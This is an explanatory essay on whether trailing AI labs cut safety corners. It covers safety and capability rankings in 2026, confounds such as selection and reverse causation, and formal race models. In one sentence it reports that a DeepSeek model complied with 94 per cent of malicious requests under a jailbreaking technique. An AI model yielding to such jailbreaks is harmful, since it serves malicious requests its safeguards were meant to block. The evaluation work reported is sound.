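# Are trailing AI labs reckless because they are behind? Selection, reverse causation and other confounds

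## The claim that falling behind makes AI labs reckless

AI labs are the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. They compete on how capable their models are. They also differ considerably in how thoroughly they test a model for dangerous abilities before release, how strong its safeguards are, and how much they disclose about either. Observers who rank the labs on capability and safety get similar rankings, and the labs with the lowest safety grades mostly don't have the strongest models. Some people conclude that falling behind makes a lab reckless because it cuts corners to catch up, and that the same should hold for any laggard, including a country.

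A *trailing lab* is a developer whose best model is measurably less capable than the leading lab's best model on the same date. The *gap* is the difference between the two models, measured in months or in points on a capability index. *Recklessness* means training or releasing a model with less testing, weaker safeguards or less disclosure than its hazard calls for. A weak model that can do little damage needs less testing than a strong one, so a trailing lab with a short safety report may be behaving reasonably. A leading lab may be reckless even if its report is long.

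### Who leads and who trails at the end of 2026

The usual evidence on safety is the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give AI developers letter grades for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades in the Summer 2026 edition, while Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

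Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also hold the top places on capability. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, drew level with Claude Fable 5.2 within the month, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

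For the distance to the Chinese labs, a second index is more useful. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon stands at 61, one point below GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi, in *AI #195*, noted. Part of the 18-point distance between Anthropic and Moonshot reflects a recent change of method, since the firm added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Measured in time, China trails the United States by about six to seven months in the estimate of ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

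These positions change quickly. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed SpaceXAI (still called xAI in most reports), Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai within single digits of first place, after several years in which one or two labs at a time had usually led. xAI therefore received its failing safety grade the same summer it was fairly near the top. Whether it is an example of a reckless laggard or a reckless contender depends on the month and on how large a gap counts as being behind.

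### Who makes the claim

The published statements closest to the claim tend to stop short of it. In *The Week in AI Governance*, the newsletter writer Zvi called Meta "the rogue state defector" because it alone had refused to sign any of the European Union's code of practice for AI. He was criticizing Meta's attitude to safety, not its place in the race, though a reader can easily extend the comparison to countries that trail. A company's place in the race also doesn't explain well who signed. xAI signed the safety chapter, and Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, none of which had a model near the front, committed to signing the code.

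US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up some form of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). His remark is about what a leading country can obtain in a negotiation, so one could accept it and still doubt that Chinese developers are careless because they trail.

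Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, discussed the labs' safety grades with Kulp (2025) in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. The article's headline singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their poor marks, but Tegmark blamed missing regulation and what he described as a general incentive for companies to rush products out before a competitor does, "even if they have the best intentions". An incentive that every company shares cannot explain why some of them score worse than others.

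Inferring a general rule about laggards from these observations requires two further assumptions. The first is that xAI, Meta or DeepSeek acted as they did because they were behind, rather than because of their owners, their business models or the laws they operate under. The second is that the same is true of laggards of any kind, not just these few companies.

The claim that falling behind makes labs reckless would matter most in the dispute over US export controls on advanced chips. The controls limit the computing power available to Chinese labs, which tends to widen the gap between the two countries. Late in 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that tighter rules on renting chips in Asian data centres, together with better defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), could lengthen the Chinese lag to about nine months, from between three and six. ChinaTalk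 estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow closely behind American ones. If developers grow more reckless the further they fall behind, each month added to the American lead makes Chinese developers less careful, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. But if labs grow reckless when rivals are close, the same controls make both sides safer. The safety case for the controls therefore depends on which of these is true and how large the effect is.

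China's conduct only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes competitors desperate. As Lawfare pointed out, more than 700 generative AI models had completed the government's filing process by the end of 2025, so review before release can at least coexist with a fast-moving industry. When Washington allowed limited exports of the H200, a better chip than the domestic ones Chinese labs could buy, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it because it wanted to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China works on catching up in chip production and counts on its strength in applying AI. A country with that strategy has less reason to take risks to get ahead. But these are facts about a government, and the filing process is largely for content control. An individual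 Chinese lab that needs customers and investors may feel much more pressure to hurry than the government does.

### Three claims about position and risk

People use the phrase "falling behind makes labs reckless" for three claims with different predictions. In this section, *R* stands for a lab's risk-taking and *g* for the gap between that lab and the leader.

- **The distance claim:** *R* rises with *g*. A lab that is far behind takes more risks than it would if it were close, and goes on doing so for as long as it stays far behind.
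- **The lost-ground claim:** *R* rises when *g* is growing, whatever its size. What matters is the slide, and a lab that settles at a stable distance calms down again.
- **The neck-and-neck claim:** *R* rises as *g* shrinks towards zero, for the leader as well as for its pursuers, because a little more speed could then change who leads.

OpenAI's position in autumn 2026 shows how these claims differ. In October it shared first place on the Epoch index with Anthropic. It lost that place on 9 November and drew level again later in the month. It was never far behind, so the distance claim gives no reason to expect corner-cutting. The lost-ground claim implies a higher risk in the weeks after 9 November, while the neck-and-neck claim implies a higher risk all autumn, at Anthropic as much as at OpenAI. Moonshot, 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, is a concern under the distance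 claim but much less of one under the neck-and-neck claim.

All three could be true together. Risk-taking might be high when *g* is close to zero, fall as *g* grows, and rise again once a lab is so far behind that only a gamble could save it. Widening the gap would then reduce risk-taking up to some point and increase it after that, and the argument over export controls would be about where that point lies. If the lost-ground claim also holds, tighter controls might cause a burst of risk-taking while the gap grows, followed by a return to normal.

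The resemblance between the safety ranking and the capability ranking is at least what one would expect if the distance claim were true. It provides little evidence about the effect of losing ground, because a ranking at one date doesn't show which labs have been slipping. It also provides little evidence for the neck-and-neck claim, which holds that a close race worsens the conduct of the leader and its nearest rivals alike. Testing that claim would require comparing close races with looser ones.

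### Anthropic's argument of May 2026

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, is a prominent argument for the neck-and-neck claim. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, private firms in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent safety measures before deployment. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, a larger American lead would relieve that pressure and improve the prospects of safety talks with China. Anthropic therefore wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

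Anthropic follows this argument with figures on weak safety practice in China. Of 13 top Chinese labs, only three had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic does not attribute these practices to the labs' trailing position, though a hasty reader could take the passage for the distance claim.

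The figures also do not support the neck-and-neck claim, although they appear under that heading. Anthropic says a close race puts pressure on firms in both countries. That shared pressure cannot alone explain a difference between 94 and 8 per cent. The two groups must differ in some other way, whether in law, money, customers, the habit of releasing open weights, or distance from the frontier. Anthropic predicts the pressure but cites no case of a lab that shortened its testing because a Chinese rival was close.

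The closest race at the end of 2026 is among American companies, with four points separating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis index. A two-year lead over China would leave that race just as close. Anthropic also has a commercial stake, since it sells one of the two leading models and the policy it recommends would hold back some of its competitors. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources. The paper also leaves open how a Chinese lab would behave once it was 12 to 24 months behind, which is what the distance claim is about.

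### What an effect of being behind would be

To say that being behind makes a lab reckless is to say something about one and the same lab in two situations. The *effect of being behind* is the difference between how a lab acts when it is behind and how that lab, with the same people and resources, would act if it were not. In symbols, for lab *i* at a given date:

effect = *R*ᵢ(behind) − *R*ᵢ(not behind)

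Testing the claim for Meta means comparing it with a Meta that has the same chief executive, staff, budget and products but owns the best model in the world. Anthropic is a poor substitute because it differs from Meta in much more than its position in the race. We can observe only one version of Meta, since Meta is either behind or it is not, so we have to estimate the other through some kind of comparison.

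This definition is narrow because it requires the "same people and resources". Suppose a lab falls behind, its most careful researchers leave for the leader, and those who remain take more risks. Falling behind has then led to recklessness by changing who works there, but the definition excludes this effect. A government deciding whether to push foreign labs further back would still have to consider it.

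Five terms from the study of cause and effect describe how comparisons between labs go wrong and how better ones might work.

A *confound* is a third factor that affects both a lab's position and its risk-taking, and so produces a correlation between them. For example, children with bigger feet read better because older children have both bigger feet and more years of school.

*Selection* is a process that determines which kinds of lab end up trailing, or are observed at all. For example, gym members are fitter than other people partly because fit people are more likely to join.

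*Reverse causation* occurs when a lab's caution or recklessness changes its position, rather than the other way around. For example, people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who do not, because people take painkillers when they have headaches.

A *within-lab comparison* looks at one lab at different times or in different products, which rules out the lab's fixed traits as explanations for any difference. A person who wants to know whether coffee keeps her awake will learn more from her own nights with and without it than from comparing her sleep with a neighbour's. But comparing her own nights doesn't rule out other things that change along with the coffee, such as a stressful month at work.

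A *natural experiment* is an outside event that changes a lab's position for reasons unrelated to its caution. For comparison, if a bridge closes and everyone who drove across it has to walk to work, doctors can study how walking affects health, because the new walkers are not just people who already liked exercise. A sudden change in chip export rules is close to a natural experiment for an AI lab, but it also changes the lab's resources at the same time.

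## How selection and reverse causation distort the correlation

Natural experiments are rare, so people who think that falling behind makes labs reckless mostly rely on the plain correlation between trailing and poor safety grades. That correlation would overstate the effect of being behind if the founders who enter the race late are also the careless ones, and it would understate the effect, or may not show it at all, if caution slows labs down. A small model helps to work out the size of the error in each case.

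### A model in two equations

Suppose three numbers describe each lab. *R* is its recklessness. *L* is its lag behind the leader, the gap *g* from the three claims above. *C* is its caution, the lasting tendency of its founders and managers to put safety before speed.

*R* = β*L* − γ*C* + *u*

*L* = δ*C* + *v*

The true effect of being behind is β, the recklessness that one more unit of lag adds when caution stays the same. The distance claim is that β is positive. γ is how much caution reduces recklessness, and δ describes how lag varies with caution. The terms *u* and *v* contain all other factors, such as a lucky research result or a shortage of chips, and are assumed to be unrelated to caution and to each other.

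δ is positive if cautious labs tend to be further behind, perhaps because their testing delays them, and negative if they tend to be nearer the front, perhaps because the people who founded labs late happened to care less about safety. In the second case caution doesn't affect a lab's position, but the algebra is the same.

Now suppose an analyst can observe *R* and *L* but not *C*. She plots recklessness against lag and draws the straight line that fits best. The slope of that line is Cov(*R*, *L*)/Var(*L*), where the variance of a quantity is a measure of how much it differs between labs, and the covariance of two quantities is a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Substituting the first equation for *R* gives

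Cov(*R*, *L*) = β·Var(*L*) − γ·Cov(*C*, *L*) + Cov(*u*, *L*)

The last term is zero, because *L* consists of *C* and *v* and *u* is unrelated to both. From the second equation, Cov(*C*, *L*) = δ·Var(*C*). Dividing by Var(*L*) then gives

**observed slope = β − γδ·Var(*C*)/Var(*L*)**, where Var(*L*) = δ²·Var(*C*) + Var(*v*)

The term after the minus sign is omitted-variable bias, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes as the product of two coefficients. Here they are the effect of caution on recklessness (−γ) and the slope of caution on lag (δ·Var(*C*)/Var(*L*)). If either is zero, the bias disappears and the analyst gets the right answer without measuring caution. Since caution reduces recklessness, γ is positive, and the direction of the bias depends only on the sign of δ.

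### The same effect with two different signs

If γ = 1 and *C* and *v* each have a variance of 1, then a δ of 0.5 or −0.5 makes Var(*L*) 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The size of the bias is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and its direction depends on the sign of δ.

| How caution and lag go together | δ | True effect β | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution slows labs | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| No relation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
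| Late entrants are less cautious | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Late entrants are less cautious | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

An example with four imaginary labs helps show where these slopes come from. Ash and Beech are cautious (*C* = 1), while Cedar and Elm are careless (*C* = −1). Ash and Cedar have had bad luck in research (*v* = 1), and Beech and Elm have had good luck (*v* = −1). The true effect is 0.3, and *u* is zero for all four. Each lab's numbers are differences from the average lab, so a negative lag means a lab is nearer the front than average.

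| Lab | Lag if caution slows labs | Recklessness | Lag if late entrants are less cautious | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (cautious, unlucky) | 1.5 | −0.55 | 0.5 | −0.85 |
| Beech (cautious, lucky) | −0.5 | −1.15 | −1.5 | −1.45 |
| Cedar (careless, unlucky) | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Elm (careless, lucky) | −1.5 | 0.55 | −0.5 | 0.85 |

If caution slows labs, Ash is last and Elm is first, and Elm is the more reckless of the two. Each of the four labs takes more risks than it would with a smaller lag, but an observer would conclude that falling behind doesn't make labs more reckless, or even makes them a little more careful. If late entrants are less cautious, Cedar is last and by far the most reckless, and Beech is first and the most careful. More than half of the slope comes from the difference in caution, although the pattern looks like strong support for the distance claim.

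Both processes could operate in the same industry. If they were equally strong, they would roughly cancel out, so δ would be close to zero and the observed slope would be right by accident.

Researchers often work out only the direction of a bias like this, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls "sign the bias" reasoning. A formal sensitivity analysis also determines how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, an observed slope of 0.4 is compatible with no effect (if δ is −0.5) and with an effect of 0.8 (if δ is 0.5). With these variances and γ = 1, the bias is at most 0.5 in either direction, when δ is 1 or −1. An observed slope of 0.7 would therefore mean a true effect of at least 0.2. If caution mattered twice as much (γ = 2), the limit would rise to 1, and even a slope of 0.7 could come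 from confounding alone. To use the correlation as evidence, one needs at least a rough idea of how much labs differ in caution and how much that difference matters.

The model is also linear. If risk-taking falls and then rises as the gap widens, a straight line fitted to all the labs averages the two trends and may be flat even without confounding.

### When recklessness changes a lab's position

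In the two equations a lab's recklessness has no influence on its lag. In reality it could have an influence in either direction:

- less testing → earlier release → smaller gap
- weak safeguards → incident → pause, lost customers or lost staff → larger gap

If recklessness speeds labs up, reckless labs move ahead, and the correlation understates how much being behind causes recklessness. If recklessness slows labs down, reckless labs fall behind, and the correlation overstates that effect. In that case, there would be a correlation even if being behind had no effect on behaviour.

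If we leave caution out, the model is *R* = β*L* + *u* and *L* = *v* − κ*R*, where κ is how much a unit of recklessness reduces lag. The observed slope is then (β·Var(*v*) − κ·Var(*u*))/(Var(*v*) + κ²·Var(*u*)). With both variances at 1 and a true effect of 0.3, the slope is −0.16 if a unit of recklessness reduces lag by half a unit and 0.64 if it adds half a unit. These errors are about as large as those from caution.

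An incident can slow a lab down, as happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Two models it was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Alabama also opened an investigation. Whether the testing was reckless is debatable. A two-week pause would hardly explain why any lab is at the back, since the gap between American and Chinese labs is six or seven months. It matters more near the front, where OpenAI lost first place and drew level again within a month.

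"Caution slows labs" and "recklessness speeds labs up" call for different remedies, even though they sound alike. In the model, caution is a lasting trait, so a within-lab comparison removes its influence, because Ash is as cautious this year as last year. Skipping the tests for one AI model is a decision that can change from month to month, so its influence on the lab's position remains in such a comparison. In that case, it helps to know whether the lab cut its testing before or after it lost ground.

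### Cautious trailing labs that nobody grades

Everything so far assumes that the analyst sees all the labs. But suppose cautious labs that fall behind tend to give up or release nothing. The trailing labs the analyst still sees are then mostly careless, even if being behind doesn't make any lab more careless.

The four imaginary labs also illustrate this. Suppose being behind has no effect (β = 0) and caution is unrelated to lag (δ = 0). Ash and Cedar then both have a lag of 1, Beech and Elm both have a lag of −1, and the slope for all four labs is zero, which equals β. If Ash drops out, the only trailing lab left is Cedar, which is careless, and the slope for the remaining three is 0.5.

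This is survivorship bias, a form of selection. A missing group can distort the relationships between variables as well as their averages. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argued that in large health studies, both the way people join and the way they drop out can produce associations that don't exist in the population. Similarly, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that a good medical treatment can keep weak patients alive who would otherwise have died, so the surviving treated patients may be frailer than the surviving untreated ones. Comparing only the survivors would then make the treatment look worse than it is.

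Safe Superintelligence is one lab that drops out in this way. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. On its website, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company promises to advance capabilities quickly "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would release no product before a safe superintelligence and that this would insulate it from outside pressures, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The company has raised about $8 billion and employs around 50 people. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives April 2031 as the central forecast for its first frontier model, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. FutureSearch also says the company "ships nothing on purpose", so forecasts that depend on products or leaderboards don't work for it.

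The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also leaves out Safe Superintelligence. It concentrates on companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones, so a company that has deployed nothing gets no grade, however careful it is. If Safe Superintelligence is as cautious as it claims and as far behind as FutureSearch expects, it is a counterexample to the claim that labs are more reckless the further behind they are, and the usual evidence omits it.

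Both conditions are uncertain, though. Without a public model, nobody can measure how far behind the company is, and a promise on a website is weak evidence of caution. The lack of a public model may be temporary, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might soon present its first.

Many other new labs are missing from the index. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that *The Economist* counted 29 founded by researchers within two years, with $23 billion between them, and that fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. Not all of them are silent, and there is no reason to think that all are cautious. Reflection AI released an open-weight model in October 2026 that scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when fifth place was 54. Nobody knows which way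 the correlation would move if the missing labs were all graded.

Under its selection rules, the index does include some trailing labs with very low grades. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute made its selection in April 2026, but it stayed in for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research. Mistral is the only European company in the index, which includes at least one company from each of three continents. These two have the lowest scores of the nine companies, 0.47 and 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It is reasonable to grade them, but the index includes trailing labs that are large or regionally important and excludes those that hold their models back, so it doesn't contain a fair sample of trailing labs.

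The data on a lab can also be incomplete. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return the institute's survey, and they have the four lowest scores. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice when a company controls what it discloses. Marking labs down for poor disclosure is partly fair, because disclosing less than a model's hazard calls for is itself reckless. But if trailing labs test more than they report, their grades exaggerate the gap in testing between them and the leaders.

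### Controlling for what being behind has changed

The usual remedy for a confound is to control for it by comparing labs that are alike in that respect. An analyst who suspects that founders' attitudes matter might compare trailing and leading labs whose founders are equally cautious. This works if the founders held those attitudes before the lab fell behind, but controlling for anything that falling behind has changed can make the comparison badly misleading.

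The reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI's founders never wanted one, its absence is a difference from Anthropic that falling behind didn't cause, and it makes sense to adjust for it. If a lab had a safety team and lost it because it was falling behind, the loss is part of how being behind made the lab reckless, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. We can't tell these cases apart from a count of safety staff on a single date.

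Suppose that each unit of lag reduces a lab's safety staff by one unit, and that each lost unit of staff adds 0.2 to recklessness. Lag also adds 0.1 directly, through pressure to hurry, so its total effect is 0.3. An analyst who compares only labs with equal safety staff finds 0.1. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) describes this as controlling for a mediator, a variable through which the effect passes.

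The 0.1 is the effect of being behind as defined earlier, with the lab's people held fixed, while the full effect of 0.3 is the relevant number for export controls. But controlling for staff may not even produce 0.1. Suppose that committed managers also keep safety staff from leaving, so that staff numbers equal the managers' commitment minus the lag, and that each unit of commitment directly reduces recklessness by 0.3. If a trailing lab has as many safety staff as a leading one, its managers must be more committed, because otherwise some of the staff would have left. Controlling for staff therefore compares trailing labs with leading labs whose managers are less committed. The estimate is −0.2, and being behind appears to make labs safer. In this example, the correlation without controls would have given the correct full effect of 0.3.

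Sociologists face the same difficulty when they study families. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* advises against controlling for the father's education when estimating how a mother's education affects her child's, because a mother's education may influence whom she has children with. The control can remove part of the mother's influence and mix in unmeasured traits of the father.

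Controlling for the consequences of recklessness is another mistake. An analyst might compare labs with the same number of safety incidents to make the comparison fair. In a linear model, this pulls the estimated effect of being behind towards zero, because labs with equal incidents are likely to have been about equally reckless. Cinelli and colleagues note that if the true effect is zero, the estimate stays at zero, so the comparison can still test whether there is any effect.

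*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) generally recommends against controlling for anything that came after the supposed cause. For AI labs, this means controlling for traits that were set before the lab fell behind, such as the founders' earlier records, the original charter, or the size of the safety team at that time. This is difficult when a lab has been slipping for three years, because there is no obvious point at which it fell behind.

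Leaving out safety staff can also bias the comparison. Suppose an analyst uses difference-in-differences, which compares how conduct changed at labs that lost ground with how it changed at labs that did not. If safety teams at the labs that lost ground would have shrunk anyway, say because of a merger, an analyst who leaves staff out will attribute the merger's effect to the labs' position. According to *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), including such a variable is only justified if the event didn't change it, and dropping it is only justified if it had no influence on how the outcome would have developed without the event. Safety staff may well fail both conditions. The analyst then has to estimate how many safety staff the lab would have had if it had kept its place, because nobody can observe that number.

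### Direction of each bias

In the table, "overstates" means the comparison makes being behind look more harmful than it is, and "understates" means it makes being behind look less harmful. Each label describes the effect of one problem if the others are absent.

| Source of bias | Direction | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Late entrants have less cautious founders | Overstates | Founders' records from before the lab existed; no change in conduct when the same lab gains or loses ground |
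| Caution slows labs | Understates, and can reverse the sign | Finished models that a lab held back for testing, and the places it lost meanwhile |
| Recklessness speeds a lab up | Understates, and can reverse the sign | Cuts in testing that came before the gap narrowed |
| Recklessness slows a lab down | Overstates | Incidents that came before the lab lost customers, staff or time |
| Cautious trailing labs quit or release nothing | Overstates | A full list of labs ever founded, including closed and silent ones |
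| Reckless trailing labs fail and disappear | Understates | The same list, with the reason for each closure |
| Trailing labs report less of the testing they do | Overstates | Outside inspectors who apply the same checks to every lab |
| Analyst controls for safety staff lost through falling behind | Understates the full effect, and can reverse the sign | Staff numbers from before and after the lab lost ground |
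| Analyst controls for incidents | Understates | A fresh estimate without that control |

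## What formal models of races predict

Game theorists and economists have modelled how a lab in a race decides how much safety to give up for speed. Their models differ on whether the trailing lab, the leader or both give up the most. A model can show which assumptions the distance claim or the neck-and-neck claim requires, but not how real labs behave.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

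A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an *e* of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's success 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public, and *g* is the gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than *g* below the leader's. It then wins, but its AI works with a probability of less than *s*(leader) − *g*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*(leader), which is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*(leader) to the runner-up. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

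*s*(leader) − *g* ≤ (1 − *e*)·*s*(leader), or *s*(leader) ≤ *g*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, its safety is

***s*(leader) = *g*/*e***, or 1 if *g* is larger than *e*

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*)*g*/*e*, which is just low enough to stop the leader from adding any more safety.

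Take two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the runner-up chooses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both scores are then 0.4, the leader wins the tie, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Losing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the runner-up. It could win by cutting its safety slightly below 0.1, but winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.1, so it stays where it is. Other gaps give these results:

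| Gap | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 or more | 0% |

Whenever there is a gap, the trailing team is more reckless than the leader. But both teams become safer as the gap grows, which fits the neck-and-neck claim and contradicts the distance claim. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's safety, because the runner-up never finishes its AI. The runner-up still affects that risk indirectly, because the leader would be fully safe if nobody were close behind.

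The table also shows that "not behind" can mean either ahead or level. With a gap of 0.4, a team's recklessness (1 − *s*) is 0.9 if it is behind and 0.5 if it is ahead. If the teams are level, it is 1. A trailing team is therefore more reckless than a leading one but less reckless than a level one. An analyst who compared the two teams on one day would find a slope of 1, because recklessness rises by 0.4 over a gap of 0.4. Even with no confounds, she would be wrong to conclude that a wider gap is dangerous, because doubling the gap would remove the risk of disaster altogether.

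More teams make this race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer in capability. If every capability between 0 and 0.6 is equally likely and enmity is 0.8, the average risk is 75 per cent with two teams and 87.5 per cent with five.

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. Safety is then *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With the numbers from the example, the stronger team chooses 0.5 and the weaker one 0.28. The weaker a team is, the less safe it now is. This is the closest the model comes to supporting the distance claim, though it fits a secretive race better than one in which public indexes rank the labs' models.

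All these effects depend on how much the teams mind losing. Bova and colleagues add to the model a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives away half, and all teams value the donations as much as their own profit, the enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.4. It then makes sense for the leader in the example to be fully safe.

### Too far behind for effort to matter

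In this model the higher score always wins, but in a real race luck matters too, and a small advantage only makes winning more likely. The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as a slope, which is how much a player's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning while its rival's investment stays the same. The slope is flat in a lottery, and for a player so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when the players are level.

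Emery and colleagues build such a slope into the race. A lab's chance of winning is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*·*d*))

where *d* is its score minus its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. If *m* is 5, a level lab that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 62 per cent. A lab whose score is 1 below its rival's goes from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent, and a lab whose score is 1 above goes from 99.3 to 99.6. The laggard and the leader have about equally little to gain.

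It doesn't follow that a hopeless lab will be careful, because its own safety has hardly any value to it either. Giving up a small amount ε of safety costs a lab *p*ε, since its safety only matters if it wins. The benefit is an increase of *m*·*p*(1 − *p*)·ε in its chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between winning and losing, which is *s* − (1 − *e*)·*s*(rival). Both sides contain *p*, which cancels out, and the best level of safety is

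*s* = (1 − *e*)·*s*(rival) + 1/(*m*(1 − *p*))

When enmity is 0.8, the formula's result depends on *m*. In the table, "far behind" means that the leader is almost certain to win and is therefore fully safe.

| Decisiveness | Safety of two level labs | Safety of a lab far behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

A lab is safer when it is far behind than when it is level if a small lead nearly settles the race, but less safe if luck matters more. The switch comes at a decisiveness of 7.5, where higher decisiveness means that luck matters less. Whether falling far behind makes a lab more reckless therefore depends on how much luck matters in AI development, which nobody has measured.

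A lab far behind also has little at stake in its choice about safety. With a decisiveness of 5 and a safe win worth 1, a lab that is level in the race would lose 0.29 in expected value by abandoning safety altogether, while a lab with a 1 per cent chance of winning would lose less than 0.02. Its founders' attitudes, its customers or the law could easily outweigh such a small incentive, so confounds should matter most among the labs furthest behind.

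When labs learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is wide and both cut corners if it is small. In one simulation by Emery and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public increased the risk of disaster only when decisiveness was above about 6. They also mention a dynamic model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low.

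Armstrong and colleagues assume that the losers of the race are harmless. This is hard to accept for today's trailing labs, which release models while they are behind. When Emery and colleagues made the overall risk depend on the losers' safety as well, the risk rose, because losers tend to be weaker labs that cut more corners and because every lab relies partly on the others' precautions.

A trailing lab may also give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that an arbitrarily small head start can end a race if the trailing competitor has no way to leapfrog the leader. If discovery takes several stages, leapfrogging becomes possible and the competition continues. Leapfrogging is clearly possible near the front of the AI race, as OpenAI's quick recovery in November 2026 showed. Labs much further back may have less reason to keep trying.

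### Gambling is different from cutting safety

A football team losing in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the laggard in a research race likewise chooses a risky technology, while the leader chooses a safe one. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) uses a similar model and finds that patient players choose the safe option when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

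A lab that is 10 points behind the leader on a capability index might choose between two projects. One would add 3 points for certain. The other would add 12 points with a probability of 25 per cent and otherwise nothing, which is also 3 points on average. If the leader's score stays the same, only the second project gives the lab any chance of overtaking, so the lab has a reason to gamble that the leader does not have.

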